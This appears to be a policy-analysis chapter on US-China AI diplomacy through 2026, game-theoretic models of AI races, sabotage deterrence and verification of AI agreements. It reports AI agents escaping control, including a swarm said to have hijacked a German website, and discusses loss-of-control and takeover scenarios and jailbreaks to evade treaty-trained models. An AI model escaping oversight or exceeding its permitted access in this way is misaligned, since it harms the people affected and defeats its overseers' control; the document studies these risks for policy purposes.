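The last step in Amodei's plan for slowing AI down is agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in 2024 and resumed talks in 2026 after a two-year break. If they are talking because both fear losing control of AI, solving intent alignment might remove that fear and end the talks. How likely this is depends on which dangers the two governments have named and whether fear has made either of them slow down.

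### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

The delegations were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials to a meeting that focused on military uses of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had been, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised the misuse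 of AI, including by China, and Beijing complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks resumed, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The understanding covers only the danger that a machine might start a nuclear war, and does not limit how either country develops AI.

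The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. A former official had urged the incoming team to continue them, but recalls in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the team "didn't seem particularly interested".

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The administration's interest grew in the spring of 2026. Officials quoted in the same article said that alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its ability to hack, so the fear that revived the talks was probably more about what people could do with a powerful AI than about an AI disobeying them.

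Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May, and he and Xi agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals at the summit and no change in the competition between the two countries. The AI talks did not begin for another four months. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected little from the first meeting. He told Reuters, in a comment that appears in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, that the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

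### Escaped agents and the Washington summit, September 2026

By September, loss of control had become a much more prominent subject. After the attack on Hugging Face, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. Triolo now said of the talks, "It is now or never."

According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, the US government had other worries. It feared that China would build a model as good at hacking as Mythos. It also wanted to complain about *distillation*, in which a developer copies the abilities of a rival's model by training its own model on that model's answers. Both governments could share the worry about escaped agents, but these two concerns were about China.

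On 16 September, Curi and Caputo reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, was open to discussing "shared risks". Bessent then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry treated the AI discussion as part of a round of trade talks that also covered tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials had therefore taken over a subject that security officials and diplomats had handled in Geneva.

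When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries should make sure that AI development "is always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). It did produce smaller commitments to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both for the Chinese side. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

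*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the two governments' differing descriptions of the dialogue. China wanted to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and repeated that AI must stay under human control. In the passage that set up the dialogue, the White House referred only to risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, without naming a particular danger.

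### How the incident channel might work

The channel could help when a government can't tell an AI accident from an attack. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could quickly explain what had happened and help stop them, giving Beijing less reason to retaliate. A document from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that the major powers distrust each other so deeply that they could easily mistake an AI cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

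The September announcement left most of the details open. On 2 October 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three subjects for the November round:

1. Defining and grading risks. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control.
2. Rules for reporting incidents, such as a model escaping. The rules would cover which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.
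3. Placing AI within wider exchanges, so that China takes a full part and other countries have a say.

This is the clearest evidence that loss of control was to be a main subject of the talks, but it comes only from the Chinese side. The article cites people involved in the negotiations, who said that the specific questions had been postponed to November because there was not enough time in September.

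Even with good rules, a government can only report what it knows. The US government could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents before the company noticed what they were doing. The government receiving a report also has to believe it. A state that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident, and the channel has no means of *verification* (checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it).

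Lonergan compares the channel to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque and lower the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks it is a mistake to judge the channel as arms control, because it doesn't restrain either country's development of AI or change the balance of power between them, and nobody can enforce it.

### The November round and the Shenzhen summit

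In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they had not committed to slowing AI development.

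Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, as he had in September.

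The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. China's account of the meeting, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the agreement. By 28 November neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

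It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described it on 24 November as set for that month. The Shenzhen summit may have replaced it. Neither Bessent's account of the summit nor Xinhua's includes a definition of serious loss of control or a rule for reporting incidents, the questions left over from September. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

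| Date | Meeting | Dangers named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | Military use, misuse | Modest |
| November 2024 | Lima | A machine deciding to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement on human control |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Powerful new models, after alarm over Mythos | Agreement to hold AI talks |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | Escaped agents, misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control | Dialogue and incident channel |
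| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Loss of control, autonomous military action, cyberattacks | Military pledge, by the American account |

The third column lists dangers that either side raised before, during or just after each meeting, so one side alone may have raised some of them. Biological weapons and terrorism are not prominent in these official accounts. Chinese scholars have discussed them more openly, and the Tsinghua document warns that small groups or individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.

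### China's position

Chinese officials talk about loss of control more readily than American ones. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control among its principles. It also covers the risk that AI will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In a 2021 paper on military AI that Lonergan quotes, China warned that the technology could worsen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

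This doesn't show how much the Chinese leadership fears losing control of its own AI. Xi's statements commit China to nothing that anyone could check, and a one-party state can take "human control" to mean more than AI that obeys its users. Lonergan observes that China sees the dangers of AI partly as dangers to the regime and the party. Beijing wouldn't want a chatbot to do exactly what a dissident asks, even though that chatbot would be under human control.

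China also gains from talking about risk. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, a position it repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China would probably have more influence there than in a system built around American companies. If the leader in a race becomes more cautious, the country behind also has a better chance of catching up. Meanwhile, China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and at Shenzhen Xi urged his neighbours to use AI more widely.

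### The American position

American officials have described a narrower problem. Bessent mostly explains the dialogue's purpose in terms of misunderstandings, incidents and testing. He has also spoken of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", which is close to Xi's wording. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

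Trump has been blunter, saying shortly before the September summit, "Whoever wins AI wins." He accepts that AI has dangers, but he has not presented them as a reason to go slower.

The two governments have therefore agreed on wording about human control, but there is less evidence that both fear loss of control enough to change what they do.

### Two things that human control can mean

In the Lima statement and the Shenzhen pledge, "human control" means that a person makes the decision. The phrase can also mean that the AI does what people have decided, which is what intent alignment would achieve.

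Suppose a navy orders an AI system to sink any ship that crosses a certain line, and the system follows this order perfectly. The navy still has control in the sense that the system obeys it, but it has given up human control over the decision to sink a particular ship. If a captain drifted over the line in a storm, the system would sink the ship, which could start a war.

Solving intent alignment could make this kind of delegation more common. A commander who worries that an AI might attack the wrong ship has reason to keep a person in charge of each decision. If the system becomes reliable, the commander has less reason to accept the delay this causes, especially against an enemy whose machines respond in seconds. Agreements to keep humans in charge of decisions in war would then matter more, but both militaries would find them harder to accept.

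This version of the restraint argument applies to how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. The talks offer some support for it, since governments have found it easiest to agree that humans should make the decisions where a malfunction would be most disastrous. But governments may also want human decisions for other reasons, such as a president's unwillingness to let anyone else, however obedient, decide on nuclear war.

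### Whether a shared danger can carry an agreement

Supporters of the talks don't expect the two governments to trust each other. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents multiplied. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the American speaker Edelman says the dialogue rests on "mutual interest", not mutual trust.

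The argument is strongest for loss of control, because an escaped AI could harm both countries and neither gains from the other's accident. American officials shared the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union for the same reason. The argument is weaker for most of the other subjects. For example, the United States benefits if China finds a way to stop its models from helping hackers, but loses if China's armed forces get better at hacking.

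On a more suspicious view, each government uses the talks to gather intelligence or buy time. The agenda gives some reason for this suspicion. An official who explains how a country tests its models for hacking ability also reveals something about what it thinks they can do, and one who reports an escaped agent lets a rival know which company has weak security. American complaints about distillation show that Washington already suspects Chinese companies of taking what they can.

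If China hoped to use the talks to hold the United States back, though, it had achieved very little by late November, because the United States had not agreed to slow down. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* records that the United States had eased some controls on AI chips earlier in the year, including Nvidia's H200. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

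The talks could still be useful even if the two states used them to gather intelligence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors can keep to a safe pace only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough, so two states that knew more about each other's AI might find it easier to hold back. But the planned channel would provide little of this information because it covers incidents, not capabilities. A government secretly racing ahead would have nothing to report until an incident occurred.

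The two governments' behaviour best fits the view that they fear falling behind more than they fear losing control. Lonergan describes competition over AI as integral to their wider rivalry. Both sent senior officials to discuss the dangers while they kept pushing to develop the technology, and they left vague the subjects that might have required them to give something up. The title of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the September summit, turned out to be a fair forecast.

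### Whether either state has slowed its own AI

In these statements, neither government mentioned having slowed its own AI development for fear of losing control. The closest American case is the June order that took two Anthropic models off the market, but the government's motive is unclear. American chip restrictions slow China's AI development rather than America's.

Since 2023 China has required companies to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, mainly to control political content. This must have delayed some releases, so the state has held back its own AI industry for fear of what AI might do. Models that did exactly what users asked would not remove that fear, because the state objects to some of the things users ask for.

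The evidence for premise 2 of the restraint argument is weaker for governments than for companies. Anthropic delayed training a model, while the two governments have so far only held meetings about the same danger. Since neither government has adopted a restraint, solving intent alignment could not remove one, but it might stop them from adopting one later.

Governments might still act more strongly after a worse accident. Each step in the talks followed an alarm, with the Beijing summit coming after Mythos and the Washington summit after the escaped agents. If an AI did serious damage in both countries, their leaders might agree to limits that they now reject. Someone who expects this could worry that partial progress on alignment would prevent the accidents that frighten governments into action, while leaving the rarer and more dangerous failures unsolved. This worry resembles Wei Dai's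 argument about legible problems. But anyone who acted on it would be relying on an accident large enough to change policy and small enough to recover from, which nobody can arrange.

### What would be left to discuss

If every AI reliably did what its operator wanted, the two governments would no longer need to define serious loss of control or report escaped models. Those are two of the most specific subjects the Chinese side listed for November. Several others would remain:

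- **Attacks by criminals and terrorists.** Both countries would still want to keep obedient AI away from people who would use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- **Mistaken blame.** A government could still take an attack by a criminal gang for an attack by its rival, particularly if the gang used a model from the rival country.
- **Military delegation.** The two sides would still have to decide what the Shenzhen pledge means, for example whether a person must approve each strike or only the start of an operation.
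- **Chips and copying.** American export controls and complaints about distillation would continue, since they concern who leads.

Both countries want the same thing on the first two subjects, so they would still have a shared interest in talking. Alarm about a model's hacking ability was already enough to restart the talks in May 2026, before most of the news about escaped agents.

The incident channel's job would change somewhat. Today a government whose computers launch an attack can say that an AI went out of control, and its rival has to consider that this may be true. With reliable control, that excuse would no longer be believable. The remaining explanations would be that the government ordered the attack, that somebody else did, or that its AI had followed a badly worded order. This would make honest governments easier to believe when they promise not to attack. It could also make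 a crisis more dangerous, because the country that was attacked would be quicker to conclude that the attack was deliberate.

Solving intent alignment might also make the talks less urgent. The official dialogue on AI had stopped after the American government changed in 2025, and fears of a catastrophe for all of humanity put AI at the top of the September agenda. Without the risk of loss of control, the danger that threatens both countries most equally, AI could again become a subject on which each side mainly wants concessions from the other.

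## How reliable control changes what a state gains by winning

If the danger of losing control of AI disappeared, the United States and China would still be rivals, and the winner of an AI race would be more likely to get what it wanted from winning. A state gains little from being first to build a very powerful AI if it then loses control of it. If it keeps control, it can use the AI, and its rival has to deal with the consequences.

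### What winning is worth

Suppose two states are racing to build such an AI. Let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control of it, a disaster that costs each state *D*. If the winner keeps control, it gains 1 and the loser loses *L*. On average, winning is then worth (1 − *p*) − *pD*, and losing is worth −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*. The cost of disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out, and the gain from winning rather than losing is

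(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*).

If *L* is 1 and *p* is 0.5, this gain is 1.0. If alignment research reduces *p* to 0.05, the gain rises to 1.9. Disaster is then a tenth as likely, but each state has almost twice as much reason to try to win.

The increase is this large only because the example starts from a very high risk. If *p* falls from 15% to 5%, the gain rises by about 12%, from 1.7 to 1.9. But the same fall can determine whether a state is willing to hold back. The table assumes that a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good (*D* = 10) and that both states get 0 if neither builds the AI.

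| Chance of losing control | Gain from winning rather than losing | Expected cost of disaster to each state | Payoff from building while the rival holds back |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | −4.5 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.65 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

If the risk is 15%, a state that trusts its rival to hold back will prefer to hold back too. If the risk is 5%, it will build the AI even if it trusts its rival completely. Its preference changes at a risk of 1/(1 + *D*), or about 9%.

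*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model to argue that a pause can be in a state's own interest. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. Racing improves its chance of winning. In one of their examples, where the states are level and the winner takes everything, their formula implies that a state will join a rival's pause if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If alignment research cut the risk to 5% without slowing racers down, that threshold would rise to about 6.8. Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. Success in alignment would tend to make a pause less plausible.

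### When speed brings the danger back

The simple calculation treats *p* as fixed, but a state in a hurry may test less and take more chances. Suppose alignment research lowers the risk from 15% to 5% for a state that builds carefully, and racing then doubles it to 10%. At 15%, two states that trusted each other would have built nothing and faced no danger, but at 5% each would build even if the other held back. Both would then hurry and face a 10% chance of disaster. Two states already racing would be better off, because their risk would have been higher without the research.

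The calculation also assumes that governments know the true risk. *L* depends on what the winner does with its AI. A rival that expects to be conquered has far more to fear than one that expects to buy better medicines a few years later than the winner.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The most detailed strategy for states in this position is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They define *superintelligence* as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to use it to dominate the others, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

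On their account, a rival's AI project threatens a state whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone, and otherwise the rival might use it to invent weapons that make other countries' nuclear deterrents useless. A state therefore has a reason to stop the project without knowing which will happen.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the danger to come mainly from an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A recursion could quickly give one state an overwhelming lead, or it could end in loss of control. Other states might respond with cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. To make these responses less dangerous, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal which activities they would attack, escalate in steps, and let rivals check what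 they are doing.

Reliable control would remove the danger that a rival loses control of its AI, but not the danger that the rival succeeds. A state that lets its rival finish can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*, where *p* is the risk of losing control, *L* is the loss if the rival succeeds, and *D* is the loss if control fails. With *L* at 1 and *D* at 10, the expected loss is 2.35 when *p* is 15%, 1.45 when it is 5%, and 1 when it is zero. Reliable control therefore weakens the motive for a preventive attack but does not eliminate it.

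This depends on a government thinking that disaster is worse than defeat. If it thinks they are equally bad, its motive to attack stays the same however safe the rival's AI becomes. If it thinks defeat is worse, it has more reason to attack as the rival's AI becomes safer. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. A ruler who expected to lose power, and perhaps his life, if a rival won might feel the same way.

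Reliable control would also change who objected to a project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a country's allies would be alarmed by a recursion, because they would suffer too if it went wrong. If the AI was sure to obey, allies might accept the recursion, and only rivals would want to stop it. The leading state would also have less reason to hesitate before starting one. Its rivals could then have to choose sooner between attacking and submitting, with fewer states to help them pressure the leader.

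### Problems of detection and escalation

A state can't deter a project it can't detect. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres, which are fairly easy to count, are a poor guide to progress because a better algorithm can achieve more with less hardware. He cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model it had built cheaply. Progress might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to notice, or in too many laboratories for them to watch.

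Mistaking a harmless project for a threat, or missing a real threat, could do great harm. If China bought chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistook this for a bid for superintelligence, it might attack a harmless project. If American spies missed a new type of model, China might win before anyone could respond. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack and so wants to strike first. Spying could make this worse, because a state can use the same information to monitor its rival or to catch up with it.

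A method for controlling AI would be even harder to observe, because it might consist of a few pages of training code. A state might not be able to tell whether a rival's project was reckless or well controlled, and could attack for fear of a disaster that the rival already knew how to prevent.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal has no clear thresholds that states could monitor, and questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. Its author, David Abecassis, suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years. They also argue that thresholds can be useful without being exact. For example, no country has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

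A believable threat of sabotage may still not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, point out that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state under threat would have to spend resources on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose less dangerous methods. They also say that races to build artificial superintelligence are dangerous with or without MAIM. This fairly answers critics who blame the proposal for the whole danger of war, but it doesn't make sabotage any less likely to start one.

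### The dangers that obedience would leave

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and conclude that a race would then risk war, loss of control, and the end of democracy in the winning country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn of war and loss of control, and add the risk of being overtaken.

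Solving intent alignment would make the consequences of being overtaken more certain, though it would not change the odds of that happening. If the winner has a 50% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, the loser has a 50% chance of living under a rival that commands one. If the winner's risk of losing control falls to 5%, the loser's chance of living under such a rival rises to 95%.

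The risk of war would mostly remain. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid provoking an attack only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, could not see how close the United States was, or expected to win themselves. None of these conditions depends on whether the AI obeys. Better secrecy doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing American research may feel it has to attack.

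Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would fight a preventive war at present, because leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and hesitate to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. A superintelligence that demonstrably did what its owners wanted might convince leaders just as well. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a race would encourage states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, and more reliable AI would make that more tempting.

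Intent alignment removes the risk of losing control if the method works and every serious competitor uses it. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to doubt that it would work in a race. An AI could overpower every other military only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because rivals would otherwise have time to build their own or interfere. But a method that controls today's systems might fail on systems many times more capable, and such rapid growth would leave little time to find another. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success would make governments complacent, much as the absence of nuclear war has made people act as though deterrence will always succeed.

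### Whether two states would still prefer to stop

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a *trust dilemma*. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore wants to hold back if it believes the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does.

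If fear of losing control is the main reason for restraint, solving intent alignment could turn the first game into the second, as happened in the table above when the risk of losing control fell from 15% to 5%. But the other dangers could keep two states in a trust dilemma. Suppose the risk of losing control is 5%, and building the AI alone also carries a 10% chance of a war as bad as losing control. The payoff from building alone falls from +0.45 to about −0.6, so a state that trusts its rival would again prefer to hold back.

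Even then, the states would need more trust. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the two outcomes would be equally bad for the United States, it should build unless it can get the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. If alignment research cut the risk of losing control to 1%, however, the United States would hold back only if it was at least 99% sure that China was not building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect because a race is so dangerous for both sides. Inspections would therefore have to be more reliable if alignment research made the race safer.

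### Power inside the winning country

The people who controlled a superintelligence would have an advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman warn that a company, a project leader or part of the security services could use it to carry out a coup. An AI that was only intent-aligned would carry out an illegal order that a soldier could refuse. Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

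One argument against making intent alignment the long-term goal is that an operator could abuse an obedient AI for as long as the AI exists. The risk of losing control, by contrast, falls to almost nothing once engineers know how to control AI and do so. Even if the first operators are well-meaning, they may change, or worse people may replace them. If, hypothetically, the chance of a catastrophic abuse of power were 1% a year, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 39%.

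Laws could limit who may use the AI and for what, but obedient AI would not resist a leader who broke them, and the people who tried to enforce them would be much weaker than the leader. Several states with obedient AI might keep one another in check, but each could attack in ways that were hard to trace, so deterrence might be less stable than with nuclear weapons. The proposed alternative is AI that acts independently of any particular person's will, as a court or university is supposed to. It would be much harder to specify than AI that follows orders, and a design mistake could bring back the danger of losing control.

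Anthropic and the US government recently disagreed over who should have the final say over an AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

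The government may have had other motives. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But the argument that succeeded on appeal was that a developer's influence over its model threatens the state that uses it. A government that thinks this way will want AI that obeys it alone, and such AI would remove one of the few outside checks on how the government uses it.

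### Replies

These effects matter much less if a lead in AI is not decisive. An article in Lawfare argues that weapons have always spread quickly to other countries with the means to build them, and that AI will spread faster, so the competition has no finish line and temporary leads bring little reward. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that espionage could make an advantage short-lived.

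If a state gains only 0.2 by winning the race and loses 0.2 if its rival wins, its payoff from building alone at a 5% risk of disaster is about −0.3, so a state that trusts its rival still holds back. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result. When the winner's advantage is 1, states join a pause once they think losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When the advantage is 0.7, that threshold falls to about 0.8 times.

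In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Nobody has yet run a fully automated recursion, so this remains uncertain. It would also affect what governments do only if they believed it, and Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They think American talk of a race could persuade China to start trying.

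A second reply is that most governments would rather face a rival's obedient AI than an uncontrolled one. They can threaten the rival or bargain with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades while each had enough weapons to destroy the other. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state gains if its rival loses control, so each has a reason to share solutions to alignment, as the United States shared the idea of the PAL. As long as disaster is worse than defeat, a state that loses the race expects to lose less if the winner's AI is safer. But a rival that receives these solutions may use the time it saves to get ahead.

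Solving alignment would also remove one argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States keep a healthy lead, partly so that it could use some of that lead to make superintelligence safe. If safety no longer took extra time, the United States wouldn't need a lead for that purpose, though it might still want one for military reasons.

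States can also reduce what they would lose by coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making a country's AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience together with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the simple calculation, the gain from winning would stay at 1.7 if better defences reduced *L* from 1 to about 0.8 while the risk of losing control fell from 15% to 5%.

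## AI systems as inspectors and enforcers of agreements

Reliable obedience would make winning an AI race more valuable, but it could also make it easier for rivals to agree not to race. Solving intent alignment might then replace restraint that depends on fear with restraint that states can check and enforce. It could do this in three ways:

- A government that controls its AI can promise how the AI will behave.
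- An AI inspector can examine a rival's secret data and report only whether the rival kept the rules.
- An AI can carry out penalties that both sides agreed in advance, so that neither expects the other to back down.

### Why agreements about AI are hard to check

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) asked how the history of nuclear weapons differs from that of software as capable as skilled people. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. A bomb needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which inspectors would have to watch throughout each country. Penalties might also come too late, because a state that secretly let AI systems design ever better successors could become strong enough to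 ignore them.

Even honest states have reason to resist close inspection, because an inspector who checks a data centre also learns about its equipment and weak points. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the harm to security can outweigh the benefit of the deal. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), which calls this a political choice. An inspector that revealed only its verdict would remove one reason for that choice, but it would not help with a government that refuses inspection because it wants to be able to cheat.

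### Promises about a state's own AI

A government that could reliably control its AI agents could keep a promise that they will stay out of a rival's power grid. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that states could also agree on how to train their models. For example, each might train its AI to refuse to carry out a military first strike or help anyone break a treaty. The other side could check this by re-running part of the training.

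Once trained, such a model would sometimes disobey the government that owned it. The government would still need good control over training to make the model refuse exactly the right orders. Scher and Thiergart tentatively estimate the time needed at one to a hundred years, a wide range because the difficulty depends on how capable the AI is. They note that a country could also use *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's rules, to make its own model help violate the agreement.

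A government that can train a model to keep a treaty can also train another to break it. Rival governments can therefore rely on the first model only to the extent that they can check which model is running.

### What inspectors can check without trusting an AI

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to check that the work a state declares follows the rules, and that the state is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and describe six largely independent ways to check them.

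| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record of what each chip did | Needs more research |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data matches the declared work | Needs more research |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Little preparation |
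| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Already in use |

Until the research is done, a determined state could probably get around the first three. The last three depend on people talking, and a small, loyal team might keep a secret.

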